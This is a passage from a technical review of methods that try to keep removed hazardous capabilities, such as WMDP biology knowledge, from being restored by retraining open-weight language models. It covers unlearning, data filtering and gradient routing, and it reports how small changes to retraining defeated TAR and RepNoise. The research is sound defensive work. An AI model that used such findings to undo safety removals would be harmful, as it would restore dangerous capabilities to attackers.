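Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set a natural goal for such a defence: the released model should be no better a starting point for the harmful task than a network with random weights. For a given amount of training data, they measured

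head start = best score after retraining the released model − best score after training a random network.

At zero or below, downloading the model gains the user nothing.

Their method has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

D(θ) − average of H(θₖ) over steps k = 1 to K,

where D is the error on the task to keep, H is the error on the harmful task and θₖ are the copy's weights after k steps. The minus sign favours starting points from which retraining goes badly.

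Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, using professional biographies in which they had replaced all pronouns with "they". The model had to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. Although the simulated attacker tried 50 combinations of training settings, the model learned the blocked task about as slowly as a random network did. The same approach gave no protection without the inner loop, which rehearses the attacker's retraining. Rehearsing 16 steps was enough for the model to withstand retraining runs of up to 1,000 steps. But the experiment blocked only a single narrow task, and the researchers present it only as a demonstration.

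Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts with ordinary unlearning and then minimises

λ₁ · average of T(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks + λ₂ · R(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after 64 steps of simulated retraining on the target, and R penalises changes on retained text. T is low when the retrained model is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a target text, spreading its probability evenly over the options. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximising the retrained model's error, as in the earlier method, but the error rose sharply in the first few steps of retraining and soon fell. When they maximised uncertainty instead, the resistance lasted through the whole simulated run.

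Like ResAlign, TAR only approximates how the original weights affect the retrained ones. It calculates the gradient at the retrained weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if retraining had added a fixed amount to each weight.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP in percent, averaged over 24 to 26 retraining runs, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
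|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, before retraining | 31.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU, after retraining | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before retraining | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after retraining | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

TAR kept all three scores near the level of random guessing, but it lowered accuracy on the exam subjects it was meant to preserve by 10.6 points. It worked less well against retraining with LoRA. It was also less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

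### Scrambling the target at every layer

RMU pushes activations on target text towards one fixed point at one layer. RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, pushes them towards random noise at every layer. It minimises

S(θ) + α · N(θ) − β · H(θ),

where S is the error on harmless text, H is the error on harmful answers, and N measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. S and H alone would be gradient ascent with a retain term. The reason for adding N is that a layer can only use what the layer before it passes on. If the activations look like the same noise whatever the harmful text says, later layers have nothing from which to build an answer, and retraining should have to start again.

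Rosati and colleagues also require that users can still train the defended model on harmless tasks. A model that nobody could train at all would be perfectly durable, but it would lose much of the value of open weights.

RepNoise was tested by retraining Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful questions with answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's replies from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74 for the undefended model, depending on the learning rate, but only to 0.12 or 0.13 with RepNoise. When the noise term was left out of RepNoise, the score rose to between 0.70 and 0.77, so that term seemed to provide nearly all the protection.

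### How the defences did in other hands

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the published RepNoise and TAR models using only the kinds of retraining that the original papers claimed the models could resist. They found that small changes to the tests could defeat both defences.

Chance alone was enough to defeat RepNoise and TAR in some runs. The original RepNoise tests presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each test five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original retraining runs on the biology questions. The original paper had reported that two of these runs failed completely and that the third raised accuracy from about 25% to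 about 45%. Over five repetitions, each of the three exceeded 60% at least once, which is close to the score before unlearning. The original figures all fell within the range of the new ones, so they were valid results but missed the worst case.

Other changes made the recovery more reliable. Retraining undid RepNoise consistently when it was run with a widely used training program instead of the original papers' code. A different schedule for the size of the training steps did the same to TAR. One early version of TAR failed even without retraining. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers instead of only the first letter, it answered more than 45% correctly. A corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

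They also found out why TAR had resisted some retraining runs. The gradients were extremely large at the start of retraining, and the first few steps seem to have damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover. Retraining that avoided this early disruption restored most of the knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their objective so that resistance would not depend on the first few steps, but it apparently still did against real retraining.

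Neither method had removed what it targeted. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set largely restored its score on the biology questions.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a defence should withstand. They compare this to the rating of a safe, which may certify that it resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Within those limits, testers should repeat each run with different random seeds, design attacks for the particular defence, measure side effects on many tasks, and report the worst case. An earlier version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on training with the same dataset. LoRA defeated the defence but hardly affected the average, because only two of the 28 attacks used it. That version claimed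 resistance to 5,000 training steps, while the revised one claims hundreds.

Later work has found more weaknesses. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports failures of TAR and a newer defence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences applied before release may have the same limits against attackers who adapt to them.

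### Scoring the whole retraining run

A test that measures only the start and end of retraining can't distinguish a defence that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore evaluate a model every 100 steps over a 500-step run and calculate the area under

safety × capability.

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score at a given step is the product of the two, so a model has to do well on both to score high. A model with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6 scores 0.42, while a broken model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 scores 0.09.

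TAR came last of the 11 models tested, with a total of about 0.15. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that it answered about 8% of the four-option questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The highest-scoring defended model used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training. It scored 0.321, hardly more than the 0.316 of a Llama 3.1 model with no special defence.

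The ranking doesn't measure removal itself, since Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with a score of 0.358 although nobody had unlearned anything from it. Each test also used only 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

### Looking for flat ground

Sharpness-aware unlearning treats retraining as a small push on the weights and prepares for the worst one. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, minimised

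(largest value of F(θ + δ) over all changes δ of length at most ρ) + λ · R(θ),

where F is low when the model has lost the target and R is the error on retained text. Finding the worst change exactly would be hard, but for small ρ it points along the gradient of F, so the first term is approximately

F(θ) + ρ · ‖gradient of F‖.

Training therefore favours weights at which F is both low and flat. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the gradient at one solution is (3, 4), which has length 5. The worst change of size ρ then raises F by about 0.5. At a flatter solution with gradient (0.3, 0.4), it raises F by only about 0.05, so more of the unlearning survives.

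Fan and colleagues report that this consistently made unlearning more resistant to retraining on WMDP, as did other ways of smoothing F, such as averaging the weights during training. But the objective covers only changes up to length ρ, and retraining can move the weights further. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that both this method and RepNoise lost much of their effect under longer retraining in tests on language and arithmetic.

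### Editing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which it changes a model's activations. The researchers split Llama-3.1-8B's activations on target text into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

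In a simplified model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k is

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If ct = 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change where the variance is 1, but only 3% where it is 0.01. The derivation assumes that the retraining data vary in much the same directions as the original target text.

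Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the MLP layers' outputs to be at right angles to the original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they retrained the models on 80% of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest. These are the results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, in percent.

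| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowered the final score by another 5.6 points. With both, the MMLU score was almost unchanged, and after retraining the model's margin over guessing was only about a fifth of the original model's. That is a much better trade-off than TAR's. But these results come from one kind of retraining, and Qi and colleagues' experience with TAR is a reason to wait for independent tests.

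### Sealing the gradients

Gradient sealing aims to make even new knowledge of the target hard to acquire. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from a limit on what one retraining step can achieve:

gain in the target capability ≤ η · L · ‖g‖ + a term of order η².

η is the learning rate, L is a constant, and g is the part of the retraining gradient that lies in directions affecting the target. Ordinary unlearning lowers the capability at release but doesn't restrict g. To show this, the researchers applied unlearning methods to a model that had never learned about 20 invented authors, then trained it on facts about them. A measure of how easily those facts could be extracted rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

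The method shrinks g by reducing the gradient that passes through certain units in the network's MLP layers. A simple unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its input. If z is −2, the output stays at 0 when z changes slightly, so no gradient passes through the unit. The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample target text to find which units become more active. It then trains the original model so that the inputs to those units are strongly negative on such text. Further loss terms suppress answers about the target and preserve ordinary abilities.

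There is some evidence that the program can find the right units. The units that changed most in the disposable copy also tended to change most when the model later learned from different facts (correlation 0.617). Blocking all updates to the top 10% of units reduced what the model learned by 24%, more than blocking the same number of random units. But the model still learned about three quarters as much without updating the selected units. Li and colleagues report that the full method resists retraining better than earlier unlearning methods on WMDP and TOFU.

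### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

Lee and colleagues took a different approach, starting with an experiment on why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. They also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to imitate the same outputs. When they retrained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. They got the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Models that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they learn the same skill.

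Copying an unlearned model's behaviour into a fresh network may make the model harder to retrain. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives for each next word. If the teacher has unlearned Korean, its outputs contain little Korean for the student to learn, and the student does not copy whatever remains hidden in the teacher's weights. Distilled students relearned the removed capability much more slowly than their teachers.

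Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, with weights

(1 − α) · teacher's weights + α · β · random noise.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a teacher's weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 give the student a starting weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.218. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the damage.

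At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to retraining on the language and arithmetic tasks as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. For a leading model, 60% of the training cost would still be an enormous sum. But many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the target capability first would add little to their costs.

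The WMDP results were less clear. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO (α = 0.25, without noise) to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it against seven kinds of retraining. It made both unlearning methods they tested more durable on biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other defences achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google used for pretraining. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show whether more training would reproduce the result from the small models.

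Distillation doesn't make an edit more selective, because the student also learns the damage the edit did to the teacher's other abilities. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher was meant to keep addition and subtraction, but its accuracy on them was only 62% after unlearning with RMU, compared with 80% after another method. Distilling the RMU model also gave less resistance to retraining.

### Why removing the information is not a guarantee

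In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that removing everything a model reveals about the target does not guarantee that recovery will be slow. None of these defences has been shown to remove that much.

Their counterexample is a model with a single weight. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer y is always equal to x. The model's output is

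a · x,

and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then 0 for every input, so it contains no information about the answer. The average squared error, divided by two, is ½(a − 1)², because x² is always 1. At a = 0 the gradient of this error is −1, so one training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is now right every time. If a guarantee depends only on how much information the released model contains, it has to hold for this model too, so it can never promise more than one step of resistance.

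Recovery is fast because the input already contains everything the task requires and the model only has to connect it to the output. The proof does not show how quickly a real language model would recover.

A second example shows that two models can contain the same information but differ greatly in how durable the removal is. Let the output be a · b · x, with the same correct answers as in the first example. The settings a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of zero for every input. From the first setting, one gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1 and solves the task. From the second, both gradients are zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes a or b. A developer who checks only the released model's outputs can't distinguish the two settings.

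Something similar happens in real networks. Some weights can be rescaled so that the changes cancel and every output stays the same. Rosati and colleagues did this to a small language model after unlearning. Retraining took 280 steps to restore the target in the original version and 25 in the rescaled one. This was a single run, but it shows how much measured durability can depend on the form in which the developer stores the weights. If users can easily convert a model to an equivalent form, a guarantee of durability has to hold for whichever form learns fastest.

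Unlearning can still be useful despite this result, since removing information may slow recovery in a particular model. A guarantee against retraining would need to limit how much progress retraining can make at every step, not just at the start. It would therefore have to constrain how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in the weights, and how that response changes during training, for every training method and step size it covers.

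## Does it work better never to teach the capability?

If data filtering works, the model never learns the target capability, so a later user would have to teach it rather than recover it from the weights. Lee and colleagues used models trained on perfectly filtered data as their standard of durability for UNDO. But web text is much harder to sort than their language and arithmetic data, and a model may learn from whatever gets past the filter.

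### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on the hazardous biology that WMDP covers. They used a two-stage filter to remove that text.

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from WMDP's biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which clears about 92% of the web pages.
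2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem too likely to be about the target.

Both stages together used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The strong filter uses only the keyword search and removes every document it flags, about 8% of documents in the first phase and 9% in the second. The weak filter also uses only keywords in the first phase, but adds the classifier in the second and removes about 5% of documents in that phase.

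Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so the researchers used two harder versions. One omits every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score about 25% on either version.

| Filter | WMDP, harder questions | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
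|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, their margin over guessing was about half the unfiltered model's, perhaps because the options contained clues. General scores hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a benefit of filtering, because it comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

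Filtered models may have seen fewer exam questions about biology, but unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain why they do worse on WMDP. The researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources, and both models' WMDP scores rose by about two points.

### How well the filtered models resisted retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models with two passes through WMDP's 24,453 biology papers, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Most of the unlearning methods described earlier had been reversed in 16 steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than unfiltered models protected by representation rerouting, with or without latent adversarial training. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over such methods.

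Before any retraining, the two approaches were about equally effective. Rerouting lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering did better when the options were hidden. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, rerouting quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' WMDP scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning the capability rather than hiding it, because training on harmless text didn't bring it back.

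Ten thousand steps of retraining still costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data.

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect the data to be the obstacle, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. The protection that filtering gives an open-weight model therefore depends on how hard it is to find and select good material on the real hazard, which nobody has measured.

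The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by mixing false versions of the biology papers into the second phase of training. A language model wrote these versions, changing names, numbers and mechanisms to wrong ones. Relearning became slightly slower on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the false papers often raised WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biology in general, which helped it guess.

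### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Models with both filtering and representation rerouting did badly even then, because rerouting disrupts how a model processes text about the target subject. No model withstood being retrained and then questioned with the summary in the prompt.

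A model with a search tool can find a paper containing the filtered information and add its text to the prompt. Filtering then helps mainly when the information is hard to find online or too long to fit in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little.

That reply is convincing for a single fact, such as the answer to one of the experiment's questions. It is less convincing if the model can read 50 papers and combine them into a plan that a novice could not have produced. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could do this, because each question needed only one short text.

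The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of the missing material only for approved researchers.

### Removing words instead of whole documents

A document filter must keep or discard each text whole. Suppose a 1,000-word article about growing sweet potatoes contains 40 words about a hepatitis B vaccine. If the filter targets medicine, keeping the article lets through the 40 medical words, and removing it loses 960 harmless ones. Short passages like this can matter. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages and found that it had learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

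Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out only the words on the target topic. They chose medicine as the target and biology as its closest neighbour, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier labelled every token as medical or not, and they compared two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

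An experiment on models with 521 million parameters compared filtering tokens with filtering documents, at removal rates from 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently did less damage to ability in biology.

To see how the effect changes with model size, they calculated

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

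After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. This slowdown grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than the filtered ones as they got larger.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and didn't noticeably lower their scores in other subjects. The token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions were repetitive, irrelevant, or fluent but false.

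Rathi and Radford retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model at predicting such text. Token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that retraining takes 7,000 times as long.

Token removal also made the model easier to train to refuse. After the same training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that after filtering, the model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar to refuse it. This gives only coarse control over refusals, however, because the filtered models were worse at distinguishing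 medical fields, such as neurology and infectious disease.

### How labelling errors affect the filter

Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford created one. They took a sparse autoencoder for an existing language model and had another model identify about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical. Running this process on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

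The classifier still disagreed with these labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, the researchers deliberately reversed some of its decisions at random. If it is right with probability a and a share r of its decisions is reversed, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, reversing a tenth of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

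Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate for a weak classifier. The filter then catches nearly all the medical text but also removes more harmless text. A large enough model can partly make up for that loss by learning more from the text that remains, though stricter filtering still reduced general ability somewhat in every model tested. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, which helps if the target has no convenient set of features.

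### DETER: adding suppression to filtering

Filtering usually discards the text it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of it to push the model away from the target during pretraining. They remove the most medical documents, which contain 20% of all tokens, and train on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. In simplified form, that step is

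new weights = old weights + c · η · (gradient of the prediction error on medical text),

where η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength, usually 5. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps can repair much of the general damage.

The table compares methods on models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns give the increase in error on test questions compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives how many million tokens of medical papers are needed to match the unfiltered model's error on such papers. The researchers applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents.

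| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Retraining tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

DETER needed over 20 times as many retraining tokens as document filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to 4 at 224 million and 14 at 521 million.

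Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. The figure for document filtering, 0.10 million, is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach anyone medicine. Much of what the models learned from it was probably how medical papers are written. This may also be why document filtering failed so quickly here but held up through 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could answer questions.

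DETER's advantage was smaller on medical questions. It stayed ahead of document filtering throughout retraining, but token filtering caught up by the end. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining suppression with token filtering but have not tried it.

DETER's selectivity depended strongly on the details of the training program. Training programs adjust each step using running averages of earlier gradients. In a small model, the error on biology papers rose by 25.6 when ordinary training and suppression shared the same averages, and by 0.57 when they used separate ones. The model was about equally resistant to retraining either way.

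### What a medical proxy shows about selectivity

Models of this size know too little about weapons for a direct test, so Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, used medicine instead. In both studies, filtering damaged subjects close to medicine more than distant ones. In the DETER experiments at 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the error on biology by 0.44 and on other subjects by only 0.03. DETER raised the biology error by a further 0.15, so most of its damage to biology came from the filter.

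DETER was still the most selective of the four methods by one simple measure, the error added in biology for each unit of error added in medicine. Its ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.24 for RMU and about a third for either kind of filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, DETER's ratio was 0.26, so selectivity seems to improve with size, although the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model.

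Medicine is probably easier to exclude than bioweapons knowledge in one respect. It is a large subject with its own vocabulary, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of virology and genetics and shares most of its terms with harmless research. The related subjects that matter most are therefore closer to bioweapons knowledge than general biology is to medicine.

None of these experiments shows whether those neighbours survive. Rathi and Radford counted virology as part of medicine, so they intended to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues tested retained biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. A model could pass both tests and still be much less useful to a vaccine researcher.

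### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models allow a more precise test of what filtering removes. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting the ones hidden during training. Researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which can help design medicines but might also help make a virus more dangerous.

Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

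Filtering was highly selective by the main measure. It made predictions for viral proteins worse at every model size but barely changed predictions for other proteins. Larger models lost more because they would have learned more from the missing data. From the smallest to the largest model trained on unfiltered data, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. With all viral proteins filtered out, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

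Broader filters did more damage to the target capability, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest and increased the loss on viral proteins by a factor of 1.6. It did almost no damage on other proteins. When a filter removed only some virus families, most of the damage was limited to those families, so developers may be able to filter out the most dangerous ones without losing the model's capability on the rest.

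Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance almost completely. The table shows how much computation this took with the broadest filter, measured on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | below 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
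| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, recovery cost $47 to $79. That is more than at 650 million parameters, but perhaps only because larger models are more expensive to run. The larger model needs 4.1 times as much computation per token, and recovery took 3 to 6 times as much in total, so the number of tokens may hardly have changed.

Recovery also took less compute for some of the viruses that matter most. At 650 million parameters, it took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for proteins from dangerous human pathogens, and 0.6 or less for influenza A, which had already recovered by the first check. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so obtaining data would be a much weaker obstacle here than O'Brien and colleagues expect it to be for hazardous text.

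Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover the capability, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. The two findings may be compatible. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data, but Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same number of retraining tokens would be a smaller share for a larger model.

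### Deciding before training begins

A developer has to choose what to filter before knowing what the finished model can do. If testers later discover a new danger, the developer has to correct the filter and train the model again. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to do that, since their pretraining runs together cost at most $476,000, but the developer of a leading model could not.

Adding material later is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining. They suggest a developer could train a filtered model for the public, then add the missing material to a copy for trusted users. They say this would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The protein results suggest that this difference in expense may be small when an attacker can get the same data.

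### Useful biology that the filter removes

Keyword filters remove a lot of harmless text. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a keyword search caught 98% of the documents about the target topic, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about that topic. When a language model checked about 75,000 flagged pages from the ordinary web, it judged only 11% to be on topic. By that estimate, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the strong filter removed were harmless, and they presumably included much of the useful biology and medicine in the data.

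The researchers regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve. Their results partly support this view, because adding the classifier in the second phase restored the MMLU score almost to the unfiltered level with little effect on the WMDP score. Token filtering also reduces the amount of useful text lost. But neither method resolves the case of a virology passage that is useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, because a filter can only keep or remove it.

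### Facts, skills and attitudes

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to steer with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

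A skill such as writing exploits is somewhere in between. Filtering the training data can remove the specific knowledge behind the skill but has to leave ordinary programming, so a model might rebuild part of the skill from that, as it might after unlearning.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier selects text about medicine, so it may miss some passages that make a model better at medicine. Filtering worked for multiplication and division in the UNDO experiments, but arithmetic is easy to find in a dataset. Nobody has shown that filtering works for a skill as mixed with harmless work as exploit writing is.

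### Whether the results will hold for larger models

The models in these studies are far smaller and less capable than current leading ones. Even without a filter, the model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from 2024. Filtering prevents less learning in a model that would have learned little without it.

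The trends so far favour filtering. It became more effective as models grew in both the medical and protein experiments, and restoring the filtered capability took more computation in the larger protein models. Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool.

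They argue that filtering would still help in that case, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the target, which would give monitoring systems more to detect. This would help only where a company runs the model on its own servers.

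## Can a capability be confined to a removable part during training?

Target text that gets past a data filter can change any of the model's weights. With gradient routing, the developer deliberately trains the model on target text but lets that text change only a small set of weights, then deletes those weights after training. The developer chooses them before training, so there is no need to search for them in a finished model, which has mostly given disappointing results.

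### Which weights each text can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It changes each weight by

−η · m · g,

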